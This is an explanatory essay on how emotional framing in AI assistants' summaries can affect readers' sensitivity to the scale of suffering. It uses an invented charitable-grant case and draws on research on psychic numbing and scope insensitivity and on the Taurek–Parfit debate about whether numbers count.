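# Emotional framing by AI assistants and people's sense of scale

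## What emotional framing is and how sensitivity to scale is measured

Emotional framing, also called affective framing, means presenting facts to raise or lower the emotion they cause. A writer can do this through wording, order, selection or personal stories, without stating anything false. Sensitivity to scale is how much a person's concern or support changes with the number of people affected or helped. Both matter whenever someone describes suffering to a person who has to decide how to respond. Charities, journalists and governments have long written such descriptions, and AI assistants now do too when they summarise a disaster, a risk or a choice between causes.

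In an invented case, an officer at a charitable foundation has $100,000 to give and asks an AI assistant how to divide it between two appeals. The first is for a rescue. A landslide has buried a house with Ana Reyes and her six-year-old son Mateo inside, and $100,000 should save them both. The second is for a cholera programme in a district of 40,000 people, which would spend the money on clean water and treatment. Its planners expect $100,000 to save 50 lives, though nobody can say whose. The rescue costs $50,000 per life and the programme $2,000. If half the money did half the good in either place, an even split would save an expected 26 people, compared with 50 if all the money went to the cholera programme.

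The assistant might send the officer this summary:

> Ana Reyes and her son Mateo, who is six, have been under the rubble of their home since Tuesday night. Rescuers can hear Mateo calling. With $100,000 they expect to bring both of them out. The foundation also has a request from a cholera programme, which expects to save 50 lives.

Or it might send this one:

> For $100,000, the cholera programme should save 50 lives and the landslide rescue should save 2. The cholera programme costs $2,000 per life and the rescue costs $50,000, so saving one person from the landslide costs as much as saving 25 from cholera.

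Both summaries are accurate, but an officer who reads only the family summary will probably feel that leaving Mateo there is unthinkable, while one who reads only the cost summary may wonder why the rescue is on the list at all.

### What a summary can change

The two texts include different facts. The family summary leaves out the cost per life, and the cost summary leaves out Ana and Mateo. The order differs too, because the family summary mentions cholera only after the reader has pictured the boy. The wording also differs ("under the rubble" against "landslide rescue"), as does whose story the reader gets, which is easy to overlook. Cholera kills six-year-olds too, and an assistant could describe one of them just as vividly, in terms as concrete, personal and easy to picture. The officer would then feel drawn toward helping people with cholera.

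Some of this is measurable. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews, then used another model to label each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The label changed in 21.86% of cases. They also cut each source into thirds and compared the summary with each third; 5.94% of summaries leaned clearly towards the opening over the middle. The models were old or small (GPT-3.5, Llama 3, Phi-3), so these rates are not a reliable guide to the assistants of late 2026. In the news interviews, every model turned negative sources neutral more often than it turned neutral sources negative, so removing emotion was the more common fault. The label is coarse, though, and would stay the same if a summary replaced Mateo with "a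 child with cholera".

Affective framing is a different thing from false statement. If the assistant wrote that the cholera programme would save 5 lives, a fact-checker could catch it. A fact-checker would pass the family summary. (Whether true but vivid writing can still wrong the reader is a question about manipulation, and accuracy alone does not settle it.)

It also differs from gain-loss framing, which describes the same fact as a good outcome or a bad one, such as 80% of water samples passing or 20% failing. Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, call restatements of a single fact "equivalency framing" and use "emphasis framing" for versions that convey different facts or arguments. The family and cost summaries are mostly emphasis framing. However, when Sahn and colleagues gave American adults facts about drinking water, schools, hospitals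 and marine pollution, people reported more worry and anger after the bad-outcome version than after the good-outcome version. The frame did not change their support for policies to fix the problems. So gain-loss wording can be used for affective framing, but the feelings it produces don't necessarily change people's decisions.

Equivalent facts can give different impressions even when neither is stated in emotional words. Bartels (2006), in *Proportion Dominance*, imagines two television pundits arguing over a social programme. The opponent objects that it benefits only 4% of the population, and the defender replies that it benefits 12 million Americans, who are the same people.

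Readers can have good reason to respond to a frame. Speakers tend to choose negative frames for things that are going badly, so the choice carries information. Sahn and colleagues describe this explanation of framing effects as "information leakage". An officer who gets the family summary might reasonably infer that the assistant thinks the rescue is the better use of the money, but the assistant may not have meant to suggest that.

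### Four effects that are easy to confuse

Scope insensitivity means valuing a large benefit or harm little more than a much smaller one of the same kind. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (Maier and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard, counting any valuation out of proportion to a problem's size. One explanation is that people report how important a kind of good seems to them without considering the quantity. *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) offers this explanation for many value judgments.

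The identifiable victim effect is the reported tendency to give more to a specific, described person than to unnamed or statistical victims. Erlandsson (2021) writes in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* that a name, a photograph or a few lines of background can make a victim identifiable.

Compassion fade is a fall in feeling or help as the number of victims rises. It is a stronger claim than scope insensitivity because the response falls rather than just levelling off. Papers define the term differently. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) links it to the number of people in need, while *Helping one or helping many?* (Butts, Lunt and colleagues, 2019) uses it for giving more to one sufferer than to a large group with the same needs. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* (Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues, 2013)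 also includes the identifiable victim effect and proportion dominance. A related term, psychic numbing, refers to the dulling of empathy at large numbers, as in *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026), a paper on whether charts numb their viewers.

Proportion dominance means judging a rescue by the share of people saved rather than the number saved. With the figures Bartels gave his participants, this makes saving 225 people out of 300 look better than saving 230 out of 920.

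The landslide case mixes all four effects. Ana and Mateo have names, there are only two of them, and the rescue would save 100% of the people under that house, while the programme would save about 0.1% of its district. An officer who favours the rescue could be showing one or more of these effects, or could have an unrelated moral reason. Erlandsson calls a helping effect "weak" if people prefer one option when both help equally many, such as three identified patients over three unidentified ones, and "strong" if they still prefer it when it helps fewer, such as one identified patient over three unidentified ones. Choosing 2 named people over 50 unnamed ones would be a very strong form, and evidence for the weak form does not establish it. Researchers also dispute how robust some of these effects are, especially the identifiable victim effect.

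### Scale elasticity

"People ignore numbers" is too vague to test. Economists who ask the public what it would pay for environmental goods have a more exact measure, which Dugstad, Grimsrud and colleagues (2021), in *Scope Elasticity of Willingness to pay in Discrete Choice Experiments*, trace to work by Amiran and Hagen in 2010. It is the percentage change in what people will pay divided by the percentage change in what they get. Applied to people helped, with two observations, it can take this form:

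scale elasticity = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(N₂/N₁)

V is support (a donation, a budget, or a rating with a true zero), N is the number of people the action helps, and ln is the natural logarithm. A result of 1 means support grows in proportion to the number of people. A result of 0 means the number makes no difference, and a negative result means support falls as the number rises, which is called compassion fade.

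Suppose a reader would give $10 to a programme that saves 10 lives and $20 to one that saves 1,000. If the gift grew in proportion to the lives saved, the second would be $1,000. Instead, the gift doubles while the number of lives grows a hundredfold, so the elasticity is ln 2 / ln 100, or about 0.15. At that elasticity, each tenfold increase in lives saved raises the gift by about 41%.

A much-cited bird study implies an even lower elasticity. Markowitz and colleagues report that people would pay nearly the same to protect 2,000 migrating birds as 200,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Scope Insensitivity* gives average answers of $80 for the smallest group and $88 for the largest, so the elasticity is about 0.02.

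Dugstad and colleagues instead calculate the measure by dividing each change by the midpoint between the two values, which gives 0.34 for the $10 and $20 reader. The two methods nearly agree when the change in N is small and differ more when it is large. The logarithmic version has the advantage that if support follows a power curve (V proportional to N raised to some fixed exponent), it gives that exponent for any two points. Figures from the two formulas are not directly comparable.

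Whether 0.15 is too low depends on what V is. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, argue that saving 200 lives has twice the value of saving 100 in the same circumstances, so a judgment of value should have an elasticity of 1. Slovic (2024), in *Valuing life*, adds that it should exceed 1 near the point where further deaths would extinguish a whole group or species, because each life then counts for more than the last. If V is what a person will pay, a lower elasticity can be reasonable, since the $10 donor may not have $1,000. Dugstad and colleagues point out that ordinary economic preferences allow any elasticity between 0 and 1, even one very close to 0, and they reject other economists' proposed cut-off of 0.2 because they see no clear basis for it. Their estimates for renewable energy in Norway ran from 0.13 to 0.58, which they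 judged plausible. This defence applies less to the foundation officer, who is only deciding where a fixed budget goes.

Measured sensitivity to scale also depends on how the question is asked. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe earlier work on how large the death tolls of wars seem to people. When the tolls were given as deaths per war, perceived size followed a power curve with an exponent of 0.32, so nine times the deaths felt like about twice the loss. (The paper says three times, but that would take an exponent of 0.5.) When the same tolls were given as deaths per day, the exponent was 0.99, so perceived size was almost proportional to the number of deaths. That a change of unit could remove such heavy numbing is evidence against treating sensitivity to scale as a fixed trait of the reader. The result also depends on what V measures. Maier and colleagues found no evidence in four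 studies that intended donations rose with the size of the group, but a fifth study, which used the economists' method of asking for a valuation, did find sensitivity to scale.

Sensitivity to scale also depends on whether people judge one option alone (separate evaluation) or several side by side (joint evaluation). Erlandsson cites a study in which people offered no more to save 200 polar bears than 100 when they saw only one of the two figures, but almost twice as much when they saw both. The elasticity rose from about 0 to nearly 1 because people find it hard to judge a number without another to compare it with. The foundation officer has asked for a comparison, and the cost summary gives one. The family summary mentions both appeals but includes so little about cholera that it comes close to making the officer evaluate one appeal alone.

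The landslide case cannot be used to calculate an elasticity, because the rescue and the programme differ in names, urgency and cause of death as well as in number. To measure sensitivity to scale, a researcher would tell some readers that the cholera programme saves 2 lives and others that it saves 50, and change nothing else.

### People in need and people helped

N in the formula has to be the number of people an action helps, not the number in need. Confusing the two can make a correct answer look wrong.

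Suppose a gift of $2,000 saves one person from cholera. An appeal tells some readers that a thousand people are in danger and others that a million are, and both groups give $2,000. If N is the number in need, the elasticity is ln 1 / ln 1,000, which is 0, and the readers appear wholly indifferent to scale. But the gift does the same good in both cases, so a perfectly consistent donor would give the same amount. If N is instead the number helped, the ratio of N₂ to N₁ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the elasticity is undefined. Scale has not changed, and there is no sensitivity to measure.

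Giving less when more people are in need would be a mistake. Västfjäll and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which you can save one woman's life with a donation, and then learn that 87 other people are also at risk. The donation would still do the same thing for her, but the researchers expect most people to give less. Markowitz and colleagues say that knowing about people who cannot be helped should not discourage anyone from helping those who can be.

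Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students to compare aid programmes, two of which would each save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. When asked directly at the end, about 44% said it was better to save lives in the smaller camp and 14% said the larger. The other 42% had no preference, which is the answer that follows from valuing each life equally. A researcher who measured scale by camp size instead of the number of lives saved would have scored them as insensitive to scale.

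The literature does not consistently distinguish the number of people in need from the number helped. *Potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity*, by Moche and colleagues, describes the problem as a failure to adjust help to the number of individuals in need. Slovic moves between lives at risk and lives saved within a few pages. Often the wording does no harm, because the help reaches everyone the appeal describes. But it can mislead when a fixed donation is shared. Ten dollars shared among eight children does not do eight times the good of ten dollars for one child, so a donor who gives the same amount to either appeal is not clearly ignoring the number of children.

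The number in need still matters. It can affect how many people an action will help. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues considered whether students preferred the small camp because they feared riots over scarce water or reinfection in the large one, though few students gave such reasons. The number in need also limits how much good more money could do. A second and a third $100,000 could still help people in the cholera district, but more money would not help the rescue once Ana and Mateo are out. An officer needs this number to plan next year's budget, but would compare 2 and 50 to decide how to spend this year's $100,000.

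## The case for keeping emotional detail in proportion to scale

The foundation officer can compare 2 lives with 50 on paper. Several writers argue that nobody can make that comparison by feeling, so readers who are left to choose by feeling will often send help to the wrong place. These writers were discussing genocide, charity and regulation, not AI assistants, but their arguments suggest that anyone who summarises suffering should keep emotional detail in proportion to the number of people an action would help.

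### Why feeling does not grow with the number

Slovic gives the fullest account in *If I look at the mass I will never act* (2007), a paper on why the public and governments ignore genocide. He argues that attention and mental images produce feelings, which motivate people to help. Numbers attract little attention and evoke few images. He quotes a description of statistics as "human beings with the tears dried off". A single person holds attention better because people form a clearer impression of an individual than of a group.

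Slovic describes two ways feeling might change as the number of victims grows. It might rise ever more slowly, as perceived brightness does when a light gets stronger, so that saving 88 lives feels no different from saving 87. Or compassion might start to fade at the second victim and eventually collapse, which he thinks better fits the neglect of genocide. The claim about the second victim rested on a single experiment with Swedish students, unpublished when he wrote. In neither pattern does feeling grow in proportion to the number of victims, as valuing every life equally would require. Slovic quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who would risk his life for one suffering man but was "unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million".

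In his essay *On caring*, Nate Soares recommends "trusting the numbers more than we trust our feelings". He describes feeling as a "care-o-meter", a gauge built for about 150 people. He imagines Daniel, a student whom a fundraiser stops after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Daniel pictures one oiled bird at his feet and decides he would spend three minutes washing it, or pay someone else $3 to do it. He then multiplies by the thousands of birds in the spill and finds that he values saving them at $50,000 or more. This makes his valuation proportional to the number of birds, which is a scale elasticity of 1. He doesn't give the $50,000, because he finds better uses for the money when he does the same calculation for hunger and disease. But Daniel got the $3 figure by picturing a single bird, and he might not have arrived at a figure if he had only read a summary that described no individual.

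The psychologist Paul Bloom argues, more harshly, that feeling for one person can work against the many. He defines empathy as feeling what another person feels. In *Is empathy overrated?* (2017), an extract from his book *Against Empathy*, he compares it to a spotlight that falls on people who are near, familiar or attractive and covers only one or two at a time, which makes it "innumerate and myopic". In his example, a faulty vaccine makes eight-year-old Rebecca Smith extremely sick, but stopping the vaccine programme would kill a dozen other children. People can feel for Rebecca but not for the dozen, because no one knows who those children are.

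His real cases are less clear-cut. After the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook school in Newtown, Connecticut, donated toys filled a warehouse even though officials had begged people to stop sending them, and people in far poorer places sent money to a fairly affluent town. More schoolchildren were murdered in Chicago that year than in Newtown. *Against Empathy*, a 2016 Carnegie Council talk, also describes a study by the psychologist Daniel Batson about Sheri Summers, a dying girl who is low on a waiting list for treatment that would ease her pain. Most people refuse to move her ahead of children who have waited longer or need it more, but when researchers first ask them to imagine her feelings, they tend to favor moving her up. The study shows that feeling can redirect a scarce resource, but it doesn't test sensitivity to scale, because the number of children treated presumably stays the same.

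Bloom would replace empathy with compassion, a more distant kind of concern. In a commentary on his article *Empathy and its discontents*, Västfjäll, Erlandsson and colleagues (2017) reply that much of his evidence is really about compassion, which they consider just as biased unless deliberate analysis guides it. They add that emotion doesn't cause every error, and trace proportion dominance, for instance, to biased cost-benefit reasoning. So taking Mateo out of the summary would not guarantee a sound decision.

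### Frightening outcomes and small probabilities

Strong feeling can make people neglect probabilities as well as numbers of people. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that people with intense emotions "tend to focus on the adverse outcome, not on its likelihood". His clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer for the penalty rose from $1 at a 1% chance to $18 at a 99% chance, while the median for the shock rose only from $7 to $10. With probability in place of N, the elasticity formula gives about 0.63 for the penalty and 0.08 for the shock.

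Sunstein then tried changing only the description. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was either 1 in a million or 1 in 100,000, and some students read that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". The tenfold higher risk raised the average answer from $71 to $194 with the plain description, and from $133 to $241 with the gruesome one. Those figures imply elasticities of about 0.44 and 0.26. As he predicted, answers were less sensitive to the size of the risk when the description was gruesome, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment is suggestive at best.

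### The argument in steps

The case for proportion can be put like this:

1. Every life counts equally, so saving 50 people is worth 25 times as much as saving 2.
2. Readers' feelings depend far more on how vivid a description is than on how many people it covers.
3. Readers direct more money to whatever they feel more strongly about.
4. So a summary that makes one option more vivid draws money towards it, even when the money would save more lives elsewhere.

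Suppose the family summary leads the officer to move $10,000 from cholera to the rescue. At the same costs per life, the cholera programme saves 5 fewer people and the rescue saves an expected 0.2 more.

Vividness also tends to favour the less efficient option, because people who need rescuing can be identified before anyone acts, while those saved by prevention usually never learn that it saved them. Bloom's example is a Massachusetts scheme of temporary prison release, which became notorious after one prisoner, Willie Horton, raped a woman while he was out. A report at the time found that prisoners who had taken part were less likely to commit crimes after their final release. Officials may have chosen safer prisoners for the scheme, so this doesn't prove that it worked. But if it did prevent rapes, reporters could not have identified the women who were spared.

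Defenders of unequal concern reject the first premise, and the second depends on experiments whose results vary. The third is also weaker than it looks. In a study Sunstein describes, the odds of loss affected what people would pay for risky investments but barely affected how worried they felt. Investments stir little emotion, though, so the result may not hold for more emotional subjects.

The argument also leaves room for vivid prose. Slovic wanted more vivid reporting of the killings in Darfur, which received 18 minutes on ABC's nightly news in 2004, five on NBC's and three on CBS's. He also wanted laws and institutions that would compel a response, because he did not trust feeling to last. Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, argues that reminders of real disasters can get people to protect themselves against dangers they neglect. On this view, the cholera summary should also describe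 a child.

### Inform, not persuade

"In proportion" is hard to apply sentence by sentence. A more usable standard comes from "Five rules for evidence communication", which Michael Blastland and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2020. They did not derive it from research on numbing. According to Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, the rules draw on the ethics of communication, professional experience and research in several fields, and they are meant to help people make informed decisions. Here they are with the foundation's choice as an example:

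| Rule | What it demands | For the foundation officer |
|---|---|---|
| Inform, not persuade | Help the reader choose without pushing one option | Don't use Mateo's voice to win the money for the rescue |
| Offer balance, not false balance | Give benefits, costs and risks, and show where the evidence points | Give lives saved and cost for both appeals, and don't call them evenly matched |
| Disclose uncertainties | Say how unsure the estimates are | Say that 50 is an expectation, and give a range |
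| State evidence quality | Say how good the evidence is | Say whether the 50 comes from trials or from the planners' judgment |
| Inoculate against misinformation | Correct likely misunderstandings in advance | Explain that the programme serves 40,000 people but won't save 40,000 lives |

The first rule forbids even a writer who is sure that the cholera programme saves more lives from picking the most heartbreaking patient to secure the grant. But the argument about saving lives would seem to allow that tactic if it worked.

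Kerr and colleagues tested the rules together, so their results can't isolate the effect of any one rule. In a study using texts about COVID-19 vaccines, people trusted a balanced text about as much as a persuasive one. In a second study, 1,034 British adults read about a proposed nuclear power station. They rated the balanced text slightly more trustworthy (4.92 against 4.70 on a seven-point scale), but those who read the persuasive text supported the power station more. A persuasive text can evidently win more support even when readers trust it slightly less, so an assistant's developer could not rely on users' trust ratings to detect persuasion.

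Following the rules can also change what people do. In one of the trials reported in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, people who read that the evidence for eye protection against COVID-19 was low quality were less inclined to wear it than people who read that the evidence was high quality. Those statements influenced readers, but they did so by giving them relevant information.

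Blastland allows exceptions to the first rule. In *Unvarnished truths bridge divides. But where can you get them?* (2021), he says shouting "get out or die!" in a burning theatre is plainly in the public interest. An assistant writing a fundraising letter for a charity is also in a different position from one writing a comparison for a grant-maker.

### Why an assistant may need a stricter rule than a journalist

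Newspapers often lead with a named victim, and forbidding that would be odd. The same habit does more damage in an assistant because one system writes for so many people. Suppose 1,000 officers face choices like this one, and each reads a summary that shifts $5,000 between the two options. If 1,000 journalists wrote the summaries and each favoured an option at random, most of the shifts would cancel, and the typical net shift would be about $158,000 ($5,000 times the square root of 1,000). If one assistant wrote them all and always favoured the rescue, the shifts would total $5 million. At the landslide case's costs, that money would save 100 people instead of 2,500.

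Sunstein argues that one person can sensibly ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but a regulator should not when 200 million people face it, since about 400 of them would be harmed. By the same reasoning, an AI developer should care about a slant in its assistant's framing even if it is too slight to matter to any one reader.

Real journalists often lean the same way, because they follow one another's stories and share a preference for named victims, as the coverage of Darfur suggests. The gap between them and an assistant is therefore smaller than in the invented case. The argument also fails if the assistant has no consistent lean, and researchers can measure whether it has one. Because an assistant's lean would be uniform, a developer who finds one can correct it for every reader at once.

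An assistant's omissions are also harder to spot than a newspaper's. A newspaper story is public, and a rival can print what it left out. An assistant usually writes for one person, who may want a summary to avoid reading the source. The officer can ask a follow-up question, which a newspaper reader can't, but must first realise that the cost per life is missing. Kerr and colleagues' participants each saw only one version of the nuclear text, and those who saw the persuasive one rated it as less balanced. Readers can therefore sense that a text is one-sided, but this doesn't tell them which fact is missing.

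A stricter rule for comparisons might therefore require an assistant to state how many people each option would help and what it would cost, and never to describe an option more vividly than one that would help more people. Users could still ask for something else.

### Comparing summaries when none is neutral

A fair objection is that an assistant has no neutral version to aim at, because every summary selects and orders facts. Even the cost summary influences the officer by ending on the 25-to-1 comparison. Blastland concedes that pure information is "elusive, some might say illusory".

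But summaries can be compared without a neutral one. A researcher could give each version to a different group, take the text away, and ask how many people each option would save and at what cost. Error could be measured as |ln(estimate / source figure)|, which is 0 for a perfect answer and the same for a fivefold overestimate as for a fivefold underestimate. Readers of the family summary might get both 2 and 50 right, since the text contains both figures. But the text gives no cost for the cholera programme, and a reader who guessed $10,000 per life would be off by a factor of five, an error of about 1.6.

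Choosing the questions still involves a judgment about what matters. A test that covered only lives and dollars would not penalise the cost summary for leaving out Ana and Mateo. But people who disagree about the grant can agree that the officer should know how many lives and dollars are involved. Someone who would save Mateo at almost any price still has reason to want to know that the money could save 50 others. Kerr and colleagues similarly hold that when communication aims to inform, whether readers understand and trust the evidence matters more than what they decide.

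Slovic's complaint is that people can know a number and feel nothing about it, so accurate recall would not show that the problem is solved. The researcher would also have to measure readers' scale elasticity.

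## The case for emotional detail and for unequal concern

Critics criticize the demand for proportion for two independent reasons. Some hold that a reader who feels nothing about a number has not really understood it, so a summary without emotional detail fails to inform. Others hold that an officer who puts Ana and Mateo ahead of 50 strangers may be making no mistake. Slovic accepts the first claim, which is about understanding, but rejects the second, which is about morality. He wants more feeling in reports of mass death because he thinks every life counts equally.

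### Why a bare number can fail to inform

In *The affect heuristic* (2007, a chapter first published in 2002), Slovic, Finucane and colleagues define "affect" as the feeling that something is good or bad, whether or not the person notices it. They propose that people attach these feelings to mental images and consult them when making a judgment, instead of weighing every pro and con. They call this shortcut the affect heuristic.

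Part of their evidence comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with damage to the front of the brain. The patients could still reason, remember and calculate, but they no longer attached feelings to the likely results of their actions. Damasio had them draw cards from four decks, some of which paid well but occasionally produced a catastrophic loss. Healthy people learned to avoid those decks, but the patients didn't and lost a great deal of money. Their skin responded normally after a loss, but not while they were considering a dangerous deck. The experiment suggests that someone can have the relevant information and still fail to use it. It can't show that a casualty figure needs a story beside it, because gambling is very different from reading about strangers.

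Christopher Hsee ran an experiment closer to the foundation's problem, asking people what they would pay for a used music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered far more for the bigger dictionary. When each person saw only one, the smaller dictionary got the higher offers, because anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad but few people know whether 20,000 entries is a lot. Slovic and his colleagues conclude that a fact affects a decision to the extent that people can translate it into a feeling of good or bad. They say that even intelligent people may not understand simple numbers or act properly on them "unless these numbers are infused with affect".

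*Numbers and Nerves* (Slovic and Slovic, 2015) applies the idea to subjects such as genocide and climate change. Paul Slovic edited the book with his son Scott, a professor of English. They argue that numbers quickly desensitise people (the psychic numbing of Paul Slovic's earlier work), yet nobody can describe such events properly without them. In an interview with Patail (2016), *5 Reasons We Don't Get Numbers*, Paul Slovic said that numbers "are the reality" but that readers may not perceive it. Scott Slovic said that numbers "quickly become abstractions". Neither wanted to replace the numbers with stories. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Harnessing the Power of Emotion*, which introduces a review of the book, describes the book's remedies as literary and communication strategies for journalists, activists and decision makers.

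Stories sometimes make readers more accurate. Slovic and colleagues cite a study in which people estimated the performance of marathon runners better from narratives than from bar graphs or tables. The result may not carry over to death tolls, which are a different kind of quantity. But some emotional detail is also evidence. "Rescuers can hear Mateo calling" is the most affecting sentence in the family summary, and the officer also learns from it that he is alive. An editor who cut it for being emotional would remove a reason to believe the rescue could work.

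### When a feeling fits what happened

Some philosophers make the stronger claim that emotions are something like perceptions of value. Fear presents a thing as dangerous and grief presents an event as a loss, much as sight presents a wall as white. On this view, an emotion can be accurate or inaccurate. People who recoil from a caged spider they know is harmless feel fear where there is no danger. The opposite error is to feel little or nothing about something that matters. Slovic and his co-authors give the example of cars and cigarettes, which frighten people far less than their dangers warrant.

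Critics of the perceptual theory point out that it makes sense to ask people to justify their fear, but not to justify seeing a white wall. Emotions may instead be responses to values that people have already recognised in some other way. This dispute matters little for summaries, because as long as some feelings fit an event better than others, a writer can mislead readers by leaving them calm.

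Imagine that soldiers enter a village, separate the men and boys from their families and shoot them over two days. An assistant summarises the news reports like this:

> The incident in the northern district resulted in 312 fatalities. Approximately 4,000 residents relocated. An inquiry is ongoing.

The figures are right, but a reader could not tell from this that anyone had killed anyone, and might picture a natural disaster such as a flood. Part of the problem is missing facts, which a careful fact-checker could restore. The rest comes from words such as "incident" and "relocated", which make a massacre and people's flight from it sound like administrative events. Slovic and his co-authors describe the same tactic in the nuclear industry, whose promoters called reactor accidents "excursions". Such flat wording is also affective framing. It may be the more common fault in assistants, as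 it was in the models that Alessa and colleagues tested on news interviews.

So there is a good case for saying that soldiers shot 312 men and boys, and for telling the reader something about one of them. But a feeling can fit the kind of event without reflecting its size, because feelings don't grow in proportion to numbers. A reader's horror at the killings would be an accurate response to murder, and it might be much the same for 31 victims or 3,120. Nobody can feel a hundred times more horror, and it would be strange to call people inaccurate for failing to, so the reader has to get the size from the number.

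Another problem with attaching feeling to numbers is that people may attach it to the wrong one. Slovic asked separate groups how strongly they would support new airport safety equipment, on a scale from 0 to 20. Support averaged 10.4 when the equipment would save 150 lives and 13.6 when it would save 98% of 150 lives. Saving 85% of the 150 scored 10.9, about the same as saving them all. People know that 98% is nearly perfect, but they have only a vague sense of how good it is to save 150 lives. In another study that the chapter cites, people thought a disease was more dangerous if it killed 1,286 in every 10,000 than if it killed 24.14%, although the second rate is nearly twice as high.

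Expertise gives limited protection against framing effects. Slovic and others asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient. When told that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, 41% refused. When told that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so, 21% refused. In follow-up work, the "out of 100" version brought to mind frightening images of violent patients, while the percentage brought to mind one person who would probably harm nobody. It is hard to say which group of clinicians understood the risk better, because picturing an attack gave a better idea of what was at stake, while picturing a harmless man gave a better idea of what would probably happen.

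The most serious objection to the argument from understanding is that, although feeling helps readers grasp what a number is about, a writer who adds it can make a smaller harm seem like the larger one. An assistant therefore has good reason to describe one victim of a massacre, but not in place of the death toll. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic ran experiments to test whether readers can take in a story and a statistic together.

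### Taurek's coin

None of this applies to an officer who fully understands that one grant saves 2 people and the other 50, but still doesn't think the 50 must come first. The best-known defence of that position is a philosophical paper, Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Taurek imagines owning a supply of a drug that six people will die without. One of them needs all of it, and the other five need only a fifth each. He rejects the common view that, other things being equal, the owner should save the five because five deaths are worse than one.

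Taurek first supposes that the person who needs the whole supply is David, whom the owner knows and likes. Many people would allow the owner to save David. But liking David doesn't make his death a worse event, and a preference for him would not override a real duty. If the owner had signed a contract to deliver the drug to the five, that preference would not excuse breaking it. Taurek infers that the owner never had a duty to save the five.

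Taurek then asks what anyone could say to David if the drug were David's own. If the five told him that their deaths would be worse than his, he could reply, "Worse for whom?" David's death would be worse for him, and each of the other deaths would be worse for the person who died. None of the five stands to lose more than David does. In the same way, Taurek says, many people's minor headaches don't add up to anyone having a migraine. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would save five of them rather than one, because the five together are worth five times as much to him. But people matter to him because of what each of them stands to lose, and no one loses more because others die too.

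An owner with no favourite should therefore toss a coin, which gives each of the six people an even chance. Taurek would do the same with 50 people on one side and one on the other. If the officer tossed a coin to decide between rescuing Ana and Mateo and funding the cholera programme, the expected number of people saved would be 26, against 50 if the programme always got the money. Taurek would accept the lower number. But he would object if the officer read about Mateo and funded the rescue without a toss, because the officer would be acting on a preference, which Taurek allows only to people who are using what is theirs.

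He illustrates this with a Coast Guard captain who has one rescue ship. A volcano threatens an island with many people at the north end and a handful at the south. Taurek agrees that the captain may have a duty to go north, but he thinks it would come from the ship belonging to all the islanders, not from more deaths being worse. If the islanders don't know in advance where they will be when the volcano erupts, each of them gets the best chance of rescue by agreeing that the ship will go to the larger group. Suppose there are 50 people at one end and 2 at the other. An islander who is equally likely to be any of the 52 has a 96% chance of rescue under that policy and a 50% chance under a coin toss. If people already know which end they live at, the southerners have little reason to agree to the policy.

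The foundation doesn't quite fit this case, since neither the Reyes family nor the cholera district paid into it. It is more like the paper's second example, in which the islanders lend their ship to poorer neighbours. Taurek thinks the islanders would violate nobody's rights whichever group they sent it to, and he doubts that always sending it to the larger group shows equal concern for each person. The officer's duty probably comes from the donors. If they gave money to save as many lives as possible, the officer has to count lives whether or not Taurek is right about the drug.

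### Parfit's reply

In *Innumerate Ethics*, Parfit (1978) answers that David may keep the drug because the life at stake is his own. This permission is "agent-relative", meaning that it applies to the person who would suffer the loss and not to a bystander with nothing to lose. Losing someone we love would be terrible, and that may similarly excuse us from saving five strangers instead. It doesn't follow that we may ignore the five when we would lose nothing either way.

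Taurek has to resist this distinction. He accepts that a third party may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die, because the owner of the arm would be entitled to make that choice. Parfit argues that the same reasoning would let us spare one stranger a minor pain rather than spare another agony. Many people who are drawn to the coin toss will not want to accept that conclusion.

Parfit also defends adding up suffering. He says that someone might reasonably think 50 minor headaches in their own life would be worse than one migraine, because they involve more suffering. If 50 people have one headache each, there is about as much suffering, though no one person feels it all. He argues that if suffering could be added up only when one person feels all of it, we could equally require that it all be felt at one moment, and then a pain would never be worse for lasting longer. Parfit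 grants that a coin toss has some value because it gives everyone a chance, but he thinks that saving four more people outweighs this. He concludes that more people count for more because each person counts for one.

Parfit's conclusion is too quick, because a coin toss also gives each person equal weight. He needs a further reason for adding the weights together. Somebody who has 50 headaches is also much worse off than anybody in a group of 50 who have one each. Taurek cares about that difference, so his defenders can still resist Parfit's argument.

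Taurek's view is harder to defend on consistency, which is the complaint in *Don't Count on Taurek*. In one example, a boat can rescue Alice, or Carol, or both Alice and Ben. Taurek's reasoning gives no reason to choose between Alice and Carol, or between Carol and the pair. Yet rescuing the pair is clearly better than rescuing Alice alone, since Ben gains and nobody loses. It is hard to see how rescuing Carol can be equal to both of those options. Taurek admits in a footnote that it isn't obvious how his view would handle overlapping groups.

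*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* suggests, as a compromise, tossing a coin only when the groups are nearly the same size. With 1,000,000 people on one side and 1,000,001 on the other, the fairness of the toss may be worth more than the extra life. That seems sensible, but it doesn't help an officer choosing between groups of 2 and 50.

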